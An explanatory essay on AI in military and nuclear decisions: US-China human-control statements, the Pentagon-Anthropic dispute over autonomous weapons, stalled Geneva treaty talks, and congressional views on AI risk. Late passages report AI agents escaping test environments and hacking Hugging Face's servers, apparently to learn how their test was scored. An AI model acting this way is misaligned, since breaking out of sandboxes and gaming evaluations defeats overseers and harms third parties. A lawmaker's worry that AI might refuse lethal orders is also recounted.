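An American law would not stop Russia or China from handing launch decisions to machines, and faster reactions might give them an advantage in a crisis. Worry about falling behind already shapes the wider debate on military AI. At a hearing in April 2023, Senator Joe Manchin, who chaired the Senate's armed-services subcommittee on cybersecurity, said that the United States had to adopt key technologies faster than its adversaries could. Defence contractors at the hearing agreed, but admitted under questioning that haste carried significant risk.

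The best argument for automation is that it could allow a country to retaliate after a surprise attack. The first missiles might kill the president, or cut communications, before anyone could order a response. If an enemy thought that likely, it might be tempted to strike first. In the 1980s, the Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, meant to make retaliation possible even after its leaders were dead. By most accounts, people in a bunker still had to take the final step to launch.

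The United States does not need to launch within minutes to retaliate. It keeps many of its warheads on submarines, which are very hard to find and could respond long after an attack. It can also decide in advance who takes command if the president dies. An automated Russian or Chinese system would be dangerous largely because it might launch by mistake, and an automated American system would add to that danger, since one side's error could trigger the other's system.

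The bill's sponsors also thought a national rule would help the United States bargain with other countries. They cited a recommendation from the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, an official advisory body, that the United States publicly affirm that only humans can authorise the use of nuclear weapons and "seek similar commitments from Russia and China".

Such commitments would be hard to verify. Satellite images can show how many missile silos a country has, but not whether a person or a program makes the final decision inside a command post. Even so, the United States would give up little by accepting a ban if it never intended to automate a launch.

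### Lima, November 2024

China made a loose form of the commitment on 16 November 2024, when Biden and President Xi Jinping met in Lima, Peru. The two leaders "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to ..." and agreed on the need to develop military AI "in a prudent and responsible manner", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden’s Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). Dawn, a Pakistani newspaper, reported that an official Chinese summary made the same point about nuclear weapons.

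Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said that the two countries had never made this statement before (White House, *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan*, 2024). He also said that neither government was about to give AI control of its nuclear weapons, and that human control was "a good place to start" (Free Malaysia Today, *Biden, Xi agree they won’t give AI control over nuclear weapons*, 2024).

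Like the 2023 bill, the statement covers the decision to use nuclear weapons but not the warnings and advice that lead to it. The readout does not define human control or provide for any inspection, and Russia was not a party. But both governments included the statement in their own official accounts, so later leaders who wanted to abandon it would have to disown it openly or pretend to follow it.

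### Washington and Shenzhen, autumn 2026

Trump and Xi agreed to set up a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents during Xi's state visit to Washington in September 2026. Their militaries agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible" (Xinhua, *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings*, 2026). These steps could do more about false warnings than a promise of human control. If a warning system reported an attack, or a military AI system did something alarming, officers could call the other side and ask about it. This would help only if the lines worked within minutes and each side believed the other's answers.

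The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, and the American and Chinese accounts of what they agreed about AI do not match.

Trump rejected global regulation of AI, while Xi called for cooperation on safety, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

Rejecting worldwide rules still left room for an agreement between the two countries. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told the television channel CNBC the next day that Presidents Trump and Xi had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and he counted this among the main achievements of the trip (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). He used the term "SI", for "super intelligence", which the Trump administration applies to AI in general, not only to systems that far exceed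 human ability.

The official Chinese account is broader and vaguer. Xi said the two countries should communicate and coordinate more to guard against AI's safety risks and "ensure that AI always remains under human control", according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). The longer Chinese-language report by 杨 and 王 (2026), *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* ("Xi Jinping meets US President Trump"), adds that Trump named super intelligence, farm products and energy as areas for cooperation. Neither report mentions military decisions or nuclear weapons, and both present human control as something Xi called for rather than something the two men agreed on.

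Bessent's own wording also varied. *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI* (Faisal, 2026) quotes him as saying that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" and that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions". The first version would cover a drone choosing a single truck to hit, and would go well beyond US policy, which allows fully autonomous weapons. The second would not cover the drone but would still cover a nuclear launch. "Involved" is also a weaker word than "control", since a person who approves whatever the machine recommends is involved.

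Neither government has explained how the understanding would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026). The agreement Bessent described may well be real even though the Chinese accounts omit it, since leaders often leave private agreements out of official summaries. But if China ever denied it, nothing in those accounts would contradict the denial.

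## Autonomous weapons and the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

American officials of both parties have promised to keep a person in charge of nuclear launches, but they have made no such promise about other weapons. In February 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic, the company Amodei runs, publicly disputed whether an AI supplier could insist on that promise for other weapons.

Anthropic would not let the military use its Claude models in fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, and American law and policy allow more autonomy in weapons than many people assume.

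### What the Pentagon's rules allow

The Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09 in 2012 and revised it in January 2023. It mainly requires that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

American diplomats have said that "appropriate" is meant to be flexible. For example, a commander might send a missile into a stretch of sea where only enemy warships are sailing and let the missile pick which ship to hit. That can satisfy the directive because the commander has judged when, where and why to attack.

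A new fully autonomous weapon normally has to pass several checks:

- Senior officials approve it before development begins, and again before troops receive it.
- Testers show that it works as expected in realistic conditions, including against an enemy who tries to interfere with it.
- Lawyers check that the military can use it within the law of war.

The deputy defence secretary can waive the senior officials' review if the military need is urgent. Some weapons do not need that review, such as systems that shoot down incoming missiles while an operator watches. Navies have used such systems for decades.

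The directive therefore makes autonomous weapons slower to build but does not ban them. In June 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to rewrite it within 90 days. The government had not published a new version by late September, according to Xinhua, which cited the Washington Post.

The US government's *CCW Informal Meeting of Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)* (2015), a statement to diplomats in Geneva, argued that the international law of war has no specific rule against autonomy in weapons either. On that reading, a contract that allowed "any lawful use" of Claude could include a fully autonomous weapon that had passed the Pentagon's own review.

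### An ultimatum in February

Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), an article on a small news site, gives a chronology from a later court opinion. Anthropic had loosened its usual terms for national-security customers but still prohibited "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to put "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. On 24 February he met Amodei and gave the company three days to accept.

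The Pentagon sent Anthropic new contract wording the following night. According to PPC Land, a company spokeswoman told the BBC that the wording came with "legalese that would allow those safeguards to be disregarded at will".

On 26 February the Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said on social media that Anthropic had until 5:01 pm the next day to agree to the department's request. Otherwise the department would end the partnership and "deem them a supply chain risk", according to ARY News' *Anthropic cannot accede to Pentagon's request in AI safeguards dispute, CEO says*. Outlook Business' *Anthropic vs Pentagon* reported that the United States had reserved that label for its adversaries and never applied it to an American company.

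The Pentagon also threatened to use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to meet defence needs. The two threats are hard to reconcile, because it made little sense to force Anthropic to supply Claude if Claude was a danger to military systems.

Amodei refused that day. Anthropic received some support from its rivals, although Google, OpenAI and xAI also had Pentagon contracts. Fortune (2026) reported that employees at competing laboratories signed letters supporting Anthropic, and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff OpenAI would seek the same two limits in its own negotiations.

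Hegseth formally declared Claude a supply chain risk on 3 March. Three days later the department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

### The argument about weapons

Amodei accepted that AI might one day be useful in autonomous weapons, but said that the necessary guardrails did not yet exist, according to The Deep View's *Anthropic defies Pentagon over AI guardrails* (2026). He objected that current models are too unreliable and cannot be trusted to show the judgement of a trained soldier. A soldier may notice that the people in a vehicle are children or that an enemy is trying to surrender, but a model may miss this, especially in a situation unlike those it was trained on.

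Reliability matters more when AI helps choose many targets. The US military used Anthropic's chatbot to identify almost 1,000 targets on the first day of the war with Iran, according to a Washington Post report summarised by the Ukrainian site InternetUA (2026). If, hypothetically, one in a hundred were wrong, the military would make about ten mistaken strikes in a day unless people caught the errors. Helping people choose targets is different from the use Anthropic had ruled out, in which the weapon would choose and attack targets by itself.

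People make terrible mistakes in war too, and a machine might make fewer. Missile-defence systems already react faster than any sailor. But engineers build those systems for one narrow job, so their record is weak evidence of how a general-purpose language model would perform. A flaw in a widely used model could also appear simultaneously in every weapon that ran it.

Parnell said the military had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he noted was illegal, or in developing "autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement" (quoted in Fortune, 2026). But he wrote that the Pentagon would not let any company "dictate the terms" of its operational decisions (quoted in Common Dreams). He also warned that Anthropic's restrictions could jeopardise critical operations and put troops at risk.

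This is a serious argument even for someone who dislikes autonomous weapons. Voters can remove a government, and courts and Congress can restrain it, but they have much less say over a company's terms of service. A commander also needs to know that the software will work during an operation. Contract terms often leave borderline cases unclear, so a supplier might decide that a missile-defence system with seconds to react counts as "lethal autonomous warfare".

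It does not explain why the Pentagon could not sign a promise to avoid something it said it had no wish to do. The department may have wanted to remain free to do it later. "Human involvement" is a loose phrase, and "lawful" depends partly on a directive that the department is rewriting. On 30 September Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would be the military's twelfth combatant command (Peniston, 2026, *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*). By early December an internal memo had set near-term deadlines for establishing it (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). These steps show that the department's plans for these weapons are changing quickly, though the new command may well keep people in charge of every strike.

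Anthropic's weapons rule mainly addressed error, where a machine kills the wrong people while trying to follow orders. Its surveillance rule addressed misuse by the government. The Pentagon feared that a supplier would withhold a tool the military had come to depend on. Neither side based its public arguments on weapons seizure, in which AI takes control of weapons against everyone's wishes. Requiring a person to approve each strike might make seizure harder, but only if the AI could not fake or bypass the approval.

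### Two courts disagree

Anthropic sued in two courts. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in California found that the company's products posed no meaningful threat to national security and called the Pentagon's action "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*).

Lin's order left the Pentagon free to stop buying Claude but blocked a wider campaign against Anthropic (Popular AI, 2026, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*). The government had told federal agencies to cut ties with the company and military contractors not to do even unrelated business with it. Amodei had already accepted in February that the Pentagon could stop buying Claude, writing that it was "the Department's prerogative to select contractors most aligned with their vision".

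Four weeks later a federal appeals court in Washington sided with the Pentagon, two to one, in a separate case about a parallel designation under a 2018 law on the security of government purchasing. The majority found "ample support" for the department's conclusion that keeping Claude in its information systems posed a national-security risk. Eastman (2026), in *Appeals Court Rules that Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a 'Supply Chain Risk'*, read the ruling as endorsing Hegseth's central point, that the military need not rely on a supplier whose restrictions could interfere with essential operations.

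On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even those with no hostile motive, and that Hegseth had not given the company the notice and chance to respond that Congress required (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026)).

The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably agree. Morse pointed to three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive. These cases give the prediction some support, but three is a small sample. As the two rulings stand, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems, but the wider campaign against Anthropic is unlawful. The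 judges were deciding how far the government's powers over suppliers extend, and did not have to decide whether AI is reliable enough to choose whom to kill.

### Cruz's "killer robots" and limits from Congress

The best-known remark by a politician about armed AI came in 2025, before the Anthropic dispute, when Senator Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, interviewed Elon Musk on his podcast, *Verdict*. Cruz asked how real the risk was of killer robots annihilating humanity, and Musk put it at "20 percent likely, maybe 10 percent" within ten years, according to Government Technology. Cruz replied that the United States was in a race with China, and that if there were going to be killer robots, "I'd rather they be American killer robots than Chinese" (transcript in PolitiQuote's *Ted Cruz*).

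He was joking, but he has made the same argument seriously elsewhere. He told a policy summit that "AI is coming whether you like it or not," and that the question was therefore which nation would win the race. The quotation appears in the Senate Commerce Committee's press release *We Must Do Both*, whose title refers to speeding up AI and managing its risks.

Cruz's preference makes sense if the robots obey the country that builds them, since an American government would much rather the autonomous weapons be its own than China's. But he had asked Musk about robots that annihilate humanity, and those would kill Americans even if an American company had built them. Beating China in the race would reduce that danger only if the United States would be more careful than China, or if winning would give it time to be more careful.

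Other members of Congress proposed limits. Senator Elissa Slotkin introduced her bill within weeks of Anthropic's refusal. It covered the same two subjects as the company's terms, as well as nuclear launches. The Senate Armed Services Committee's June draft of the defence act also included rules on autonomous weapons.

Congress could settle part of the argument by prohibiting some uses by statute. "Any lawful use" would then exclude those uses. This would also answer Parnell's objection to a company setting the limits, because elected politicians would have set them.

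### The Geneva talks

António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, called machines that can kill without human control "politically unacceptable, morally repugnant" and said international law should ban them, as WZDM reported. He set 2026 as the deadline for a legally binding solution.

Countries have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 member states that restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. Its members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement.

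A group of government experts finished its report on 4 September 2026. On the last day, American and Russian diplomats got several safeguards removed, according to a Washington Post report cited by Xinhua and in IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026). One safeguard would have required people to review targets chosen by AI before a strike. Others would have required weapons to work "predictably" and "reliably", and users to take ethics into account. The United States and Russia each brought about ten lawyers to the closed session where the changes were made, and smaller delegations struggled to keep up.

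Human Rights Watch (2026) had urged the meeting to keep the wording on predictable and reliable weapons. Amodei had also said that current AI lacked reliability. Xinhua noted that some of the deleted provisions resembled the Pentagon's 2023 directive. American diplomats were thus resisting international commitments similar to rules their own military already had. Their position may be consistent, since a government can follow its own rule without wanting to promise other countries that it will keep it.

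The full conference met in Geneva from 16 November. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push to negotiate a binding treaty and wanted to finish within a year, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), which summarises the Guardian's reporting.

*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the wording was weakened over the last night. Løvold works for Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty. A proposed "protocol", the convention's term for a binding agreement on a type of weapon, became "an instrument" with binding and non-binding parts. At about two in the morning, the text still included a statement that countries would "negotiate" and the phrase "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia objected to both, and they were gone by 3:30.

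The countries agreed to "elaborate" an instrument during 2027 and 2028 and to decide later whether it will be binding, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The Swiss ambassador who chaired the conference called this a "significant step forward". Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, also praised it but acknowledged that people could view it negatively, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Guterres had wanted a binding agreement by the end of the year, when he leaves office, but did not get one.

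Most countries support binding rules, though the count depends on what is asked. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counts 130 countries that support a binding agreement and about a dozen that oppose one, including the United States, Israel and Russia (Edwards (2026), in *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots*). During the conference, it counted 98 that supported negotiating one or were open to it.

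The opponents mostly argue that existing law is enough. The law of war already forbids armies from attacking civilians, or from attacking without distinguishing civilians from soldiers, whatever weapon they use.

- **United States:** It prefers voluntary standards and wants each country to apply the law of war to its own weapons. The position long predates Trump. In 2023, under President Biden, the State Department (2023) said it was "not the right time" to begin negotiating a binding agreement.
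- **Russia:** It says that existing law already covers autonomous weapons and that talks must balance humanitarian concerns against countries' defence interests.
- **Israel:** It joined the United States and Russia in opposing a timetable for a binding agreement, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Talks* (2026).
- **Britain:** It did not back an October call by 50 countries for a strict negotiating mandate, though France and Germany did.

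Supporters of a treaty reply that governments wrote the laws of war for decisions made by people. If a soldier deliberately shoots a civilian, a court can ask what the soldier knew and intended. But the commander of a machine that shoots a civilian by mistake may have expected it to work, and its programmer may never have imagined that situation. A duty to have a person check each target would make it clearer who was responsible, but the September report no longer includes that duty.

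Løvold argues that countries serious about binding rules will now have to negotiate them elsewhere. Governments did this with anti-personnel landmines in 1997 and cluster bombs in 2008 and got strong bans, but the United States, Russia and China have not joined either treaty. The two countries that did most to weaken the text on autonomous weapons are both developing them, so a treaty they don't join would leave out some of the most important militaries.

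## What members of Congress have said about AI danger

Blumenthal, Markey, Lieu and Cruz are among the most outspoken on AI of the 535 members of Congress, and their statements don't show what the rest think. In 2026 an independent reviewer tried to cover every member, spending about $300 to have Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 search the web for each one's public statements on AI. OpenAI's GPT-4o then scored the members on how seriously they take AGI, how much they worry about AI as a threat to humanity, and how far competition with China drives their views. The reviewer plotted these scores against ideology ratings from GovTrack, a website that tracks Congress.

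Claude found no substantial quotations from 151 members, more than a quarter of Congress. Some may have no view, and others may have spoken only at town halls or in closed briefings, where a web search would not find their remarks.

Roughly 20 members seemed to take AGI seriously, or about one in twenty of those with anything on record. Party made no visible difference. The reviewer listed ten Democrats, ten Republicans and Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent who sits with the Democrats.

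The parties differ more on whether AI threatens humanity as a whole. Most of the members who scored highest on that worry were Democrats, although the reviewer thought the full plot looked mostly like noise. The reviewer also labeled ten of the eleven Democrats and independents among the 21 as having at least some concern about safety, but only four of the ten Republicans, and two of those four labels were tentative.

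Most members of both parties bring up China when they talk about AI. On the reviewer's scale, 0 meant a member did not mention China or thought it irrelevant, 50 meant China was one motive among several, and 100 meant it was the only motive. The most conservative members were more likely than the most progressive to treat China as the only motive.

The scores are rough. GPT-4o based each one on a few remarks, and the reviewer spot-checked only some of them, finding them reasonable but noisy. The reviewer also checked many of the quotations against their sources, including all those in the published summary, and found at least one minor mistake.

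Some of the labels rest on little evidence. Dan Crenshaw, a Texas Republican, is on the list because in 2023 he recorded a podcast with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who argues that superintelligence would probably kill everyone. The summary's only quotation from Eric Burlison, a Missouri Republican, is a prediction that AI will be among "the most consequential technology transformations of the century", which a person could believe without having any view on AGI. The reviewer classified Slotkin as mostly worried about China, but she has compared the questions AI raises to those raised by nuclear weapons, and she introduced the March 2026 bill against AI nuclear launches.

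The statements also predate the summer of 2026. That July, an OpenAI model escaped its test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, another AI company. *For some, so-called 'Skynet Day' came too close to sci-fi* (Kellman and Bahr, 2026) describes the alarm that followed. Some members have probably changed their minds since, and those changes would not appear in the review.

### The dangers they name

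Of the quotations in the reviewer's summary, only the one from Rounds is about disease. He warned of new pandemics and added that people could use AI to alter genes in ways that would be very hard to defend against. He was talking about deliberate misuse, but he did not say whether the attacker would be a government or a lone individual, or which stage of an attack AI would make easier.

None of the quotations is about AI taking control of weapons. The reviewer picked only one or two remarks from each member, so this is weak evidence that the others are unconcerned. For instance, Blumenthal raised both dangers in 2023, but the summary quotes only his general call for urgency.

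Brad Sherman, a California Democrat, expects to see new species more intelligent than people. He said the last higher intelligence to arrive was our own ancestors, and "it did not work out so well for the Neanderthals". The comparison doesn't explain how AI would cause harm. Neanderthals did not design early humans or train them to be helpful, and early humans competed with Neanderthals for food and land, which an AI system has no inherited need to do. People who share Sherman's fear usually answer that resources people need would help an AI pursue almost any ambitious goal.

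Foster also reasons from evolution but draws a narrower conclusion. He says many of the strategies living things have evolved are deceptive, and he sees a parallel in how AI algorithms develop. Unlike the arrival of a rival species, deception is something researchers can test for in today's models.

At a June 2025 hearing of the House committee on competition with China, Jill Tokuda, a Hawaii Democrat, asked whether a loss of control "by any nation-state, including our own" could produce an independent AGI or superintelligence that the whole world would have to contend with, according to Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI*. Raja Krishnamoorthi, an Illinois Democrat, said at the same hearing that neither American nor Chinese AI should be released "until we know it's safe", and that he was writing an AGI Safety Act.

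Beyer, who does not claim that a catastrophe is likely, said he could not ignore even a one-in-a-thousand chance of the end of humanity, because "one in a 1000 happens". This is an argument from expected loss, the probability of a harm multiplied by its size. A one-in-a-thousand chance of killing eight billion people is an expected loss of eight million deaths. With Andrew Ng's rough figure of 1 in 10 million, the expected loss is 800 deaths.

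So a great deal depends on a probability that nobody can measure. Beyer takes the risk seriously because thoughtful people such as Geoffrey Hinton do. Debbie Wasserman Schultz, a Florida Democrat, similarly says of the experts who helped create the technology, "We might want to listen." A sceptic could object that this reasoning would allow any sufficiently frightening story to justify almost any precaution. The objection is weaker when some of the people telling the story built the technology, though Ng and others with similar expertise disagree with them.

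Nancy Mace, a South Carolina Republican, said that if the United States falls behind China in AI, "all other risks will seem tame by comparison". Senator Pete Ricketts, a Nebraska Republican, compared the contest to the race to the moon, but said that its finish line is far less clear and may be AGI. Mace and Ricketts may expect machines as powerful as the ones Sherman imagines, but they are more afraid of the Chinese government owning such machines than of the machines themselves.

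Bruce Westerman, an Arkansas Republican, seems to share both Sherman's fear, which is a reason to slow down, and Mace's, which is a reason to speed up. He said that humankind might have been better off if it had never discovered AI, but that "the cat's out of the bag" and the question now is who wins the race.

Members discussed weapons at a House Oversight subcommittee's roundtable in April 2026, but seldom the danger of killer robots. John McGuire, a Virginia Republican, worried that an AI system might judge a lethal action immoral and stop American forces from taking it, according to *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), a news report republished by Rep. Dave Min's office. That would also be a loss of control over weapons, because commanders would be unable to fire them. Two months before the roundtable, Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use Claude in fully autonomous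 weapons.

At the same meeting, Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican and former Navy SEAL, asked whether the country might be "simultaneously engineering our own destruction". Robert Atkinson, founder of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, told the members, "I don't think it's going to kill us." He still wanted the government to put serious money into AI safety research, because people need to know much more about how the models work.

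### Do members who know the technology worry more?

Three of the members most concerned about AI safety have some technical training: Foster in physics, Lieu in computer science and Beyer in machine learning. Lieu has said that AI could "destroy the world, literally".

But three people are too few to support the claim, and the reviewer found them by looking for technical training among the worried members. A fair test would start with every technically trained member and count how many are worried. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican with a master's degree in artificial intelligence, is not on the list of 21. If Congress had five members with comparable training, the three worried ones would be 60 percent of them, and if one member changed their mind, the share would become 40 or 80 percent. Five is an invented number, since the real one depends on what training counts as comparable.

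It is also unclear whether training caused the worry. Foster was programming neural networks in the 1990s but says he has become much more worried over the last five years, so something other than his training must have changed his mind, most likely the progress of AI. Beyer was already in Congress when he went back to university, so concern about AI may have led him to study it. All three are also Democrats, and the reviewer found more of this kind of worry among Democrats anyway.

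### Local and state officials

Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, surveyed 524 elected county, city and township officials in spring 2022 and another 504 a year later. OpenAI released ChatGPT between the two surveys.

Most of the officials expected AI to do harm between 2025 and 2050. Across the two surveys, 83 percent thought it would increase surveillance, 69 percent misinformation and 59 percent political polarisation. They also became more pessimistic about AI's overall effect up to 2100. In 2022, 37 percent expected it to be positive and 35 percent negative. In 2023, the figures were 22 percent and 55 percent.

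Support for government regulation of AI rose from 56 to 74 percent over the same year. Support rose from 43 to 68 percent among Republicans and from 75 to 84 percent among Democrats. The two parties held similar views about most of AI's effects and disagreed more about what government should do.

None of these main results concerns AI-made pathogens, AI control of weapons or human extinction. The closest questions were about international conflict and the chance of a great-power war, and roughly a quarter of the officials answered "don't know" to each. An official who expected AI to be very bad for the world by 2100 might have been thinking of a pandemic or of unemployment. More educated officials worried less than others about great-power war but more about surveillance. Only 30 percent of the officials felt well enough informed to make decisions about AI in their own jobs.

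Thirty-one state governments had set up committees to study AI, and 18 had published reports. *Regulating AI* (Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) compared those reports with the AI Risk Repository, a catalogue of more than 700 risks drawn from 65 documents and sorted into 24 categories. A risk counted if a report mentioned it at all.

| Risk | Research documents that mention it | State reports that mention it |
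|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 57% | 16% |
| AI pursuing its own goals against human ones | 48% | 0% |
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 25% | 11% |
| False or misleading information | 37% | 44% |
| AI that works worse for some groups of people | 17% | 50% |

The 16 percent figure represents three of the 18 reports. The paper's main text gives 13 percent, which doesn't match any whole number of reports out of 18. Because the category includes hacking, those three reports may not have discussed biological or nuclear weapons.

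Some of the gap arises because the research documents were selected for cataloguing risks, as Migineishvili and colleagues acknowledge. The committees had broader jobs, which often included finding ways for AI to help the local economy and public services. A state government can also do little about nuclear command systems.

Of the 35 outside contributors to New Jersey's report, 19 came from industry, 11 from universities and three from civic groups. Industry's large share could have led the committee to focus less on catastrophic risk, although the heads of several AI companies have warned about it.

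Neither study included a question about whether officials expected a catastrophe. The committees chose their own subjects, so the zero in the table means none of them wrote about AI pursuing its own goals. Their members may never have considered the idea, or may have thought it was a matter for the federal government.

### Briefings, constituents and films

Hearings provide the best evidence of where politicians get their ideas about the danger, because members sometimes repeat what a witness has just told them. Blumenthal's two-year timeline for biological attacks came from Amodei's testimony. In June 2025 Tokuda told a witness, Mark Beall, that his testimony "makes clear" that superintelligence is one of the largest existential threats, before asking about loss of control. Dusty Johnson, a South Dakota Republican, told Beall he suspected that the hearing had "scared the hell out of many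 of these committee members".

Beall is a former Pentagon official who handles government affairs for the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group. The exchange shows that he supplied the argument Tokuda used, though she may already have been worried.

Many members need help understanding AI. Senator Dick Durbin, an Illinois Democrat, said the committees responsible for AI were "hardly up to the challenge" in their knowledge of it, according to SAN's *Senate chairman says Congress 'hardly up to the challenge' of regulating AI*. In summer 2023 the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group held three educational briefings for senators, ending with the first classified briefing on AI for the whole Senate. Universities also teach congressional staff. Stanford HAI's *Congressional Boot Camp on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), for example, is a three-day course in August.

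Campaigners also seek out politicians and their staff. In *Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk*, Orpheus and hath discuss the 50 to 70 meetings Orpheus held with congressional staff in May and June 2023. Blumenthal's hearing followed in July, but the timing alone does not show that the meetings affected what any senator said there.

The most detailed account of such briefings covers UK politicians, not members of Congress, and comes from an interested party, ControlAI, a non-profit that wants a worldwide ban on developing superintelligence. *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, by its policy adviser Leticia García Martínez, describes 140 introductory briefings held between September 2024 and February 2026 with politicians from the House of Commons, the House of Lords and the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures.

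After the first 70 or so briefings, García Martínez (2025) estimated in *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* that 80 to 85 percent of the parliamentarians were only somewhat familiar with AI, mainly from using chatbots for simple tasks. The briefers showed the parliamentarians the May 2023 statement on extinction and its signatories, along with opinion polls and press cuttings, rather than asking them to take a campaigner's word for the danger.

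About one in three of that first group agreed to support ControlAI's statement, which cites the extinction warning and calls for binding rules on the most powerful AI systems. Parliamentary staff had predicted that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction". By February 2026, more than 100 parliamentarians had signed.

García Martínez points out that a signature is better evidence than a polite reception because it commits a politician in public. But it doesn't show how likely the signatory thinks extinction is, or what they think would cause it. ControlAI's statement doesn't mention pathogens or weapons. The politicians who accepted a meeting may also have been more open to the message than those who didn't, and nobody tracked a similar group that wasn't briefed. García Martínez also credits other causes, including public anger about deepfakes and the visible speed of AI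 progress.

In these meetings, a politician's party mattered less than personal background, such as whether they had studied computer science. That fits the American reviewer's interest in technical training, but García Martínez does not say that those who had studied it were more worried.

ControlAI counts more than 100 briefings for members of Congress and their staff, though the count doesn't show how many of them were persuaded. Technology companies have far more access. García Martínez cites a tally of 299 federal lobbyists working for Meta, OpenAI, Alphabet and Amazon in 2024. Those lobbyists work on many issues besides AI, but British parliamentarians told ControlAI that technology firms often lobbied them about AI's benefits.

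Constituents' views are harder to separate from the campaigns. Blumenthal's 2023 remark about voters gripped by science fiction is direct testimony about what he was hearing, but campaigns organise much of the mail. Subscribers to ControlAI's mailing list in Britain have sent more than 10,000 emails, according to *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*. In its account of its American work, ControlAI counts more than 195,000 messages from constituents to elected officials. The senders may be sincere, but the number of messages also reflects how easy the campaign made it to send one.

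The evidence about films is mostly anecdotal. In *The Terminator* and its sequels, a military network called Skynet takes over American strategic defence, becomes self-aware and starts a nuclear war. The story combines people giving a machine control with the machine seizing it, so a politician who pictures Skynet may overlook that an obedient system could start a war by mistake.

Officials do borrow terms from science fiction. Kellman and Bahr recall that in 2016 General Paul Selva, then the second-highest-ranking officer in the American military, spoke of a "Terminator conundrum". He meant the problem of machines that can make and carry out life-or-death decisions before people have agreed on the rules. That is a precise policy question, and it does not depend on the film. Sanders and Blumenthal have both mentioned science fiction to say that the danger is no longer fictional.

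The closest thing to documented influence from a film is President Joe Biden's reaction to a *Mission: Impossible* film he watched in 2023, in which the villain is a rogue AI. His deputy chief of staff, Bruce Reed, said afterwards that Biden had seen plenty more to worry about. Biden had already met AI scientists and company leaders that year, and Reed's remark suggests that the film added to worries he already had.

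## September 2026: a resignation, bills in Congress and the president's "hoax" reply

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 700 agents joined the attack and that their main aim seems to have been to learn how OpenAI scored the test. Huamani (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* that OpenAI and Anthropic announced about a week apart that their models had got out of test environments and into real computer systems.

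### A resignation and a call to slow down

On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, announced on X that he was leaving the company. He had been there for four months and said he had spent three years doing research at Anthropic and OpenAI. He accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives", and wrote that the people building AI believe "it could kill us all by the end of the decade". His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight.

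Coxon was describing loss of control. He expected systems that could "hack anything", transform any field overnight and "acquire real power and resources". Such a system might be able to seize weapons or design a pathogen, but Coxon does not mention either in the posts that Huamani quotes.

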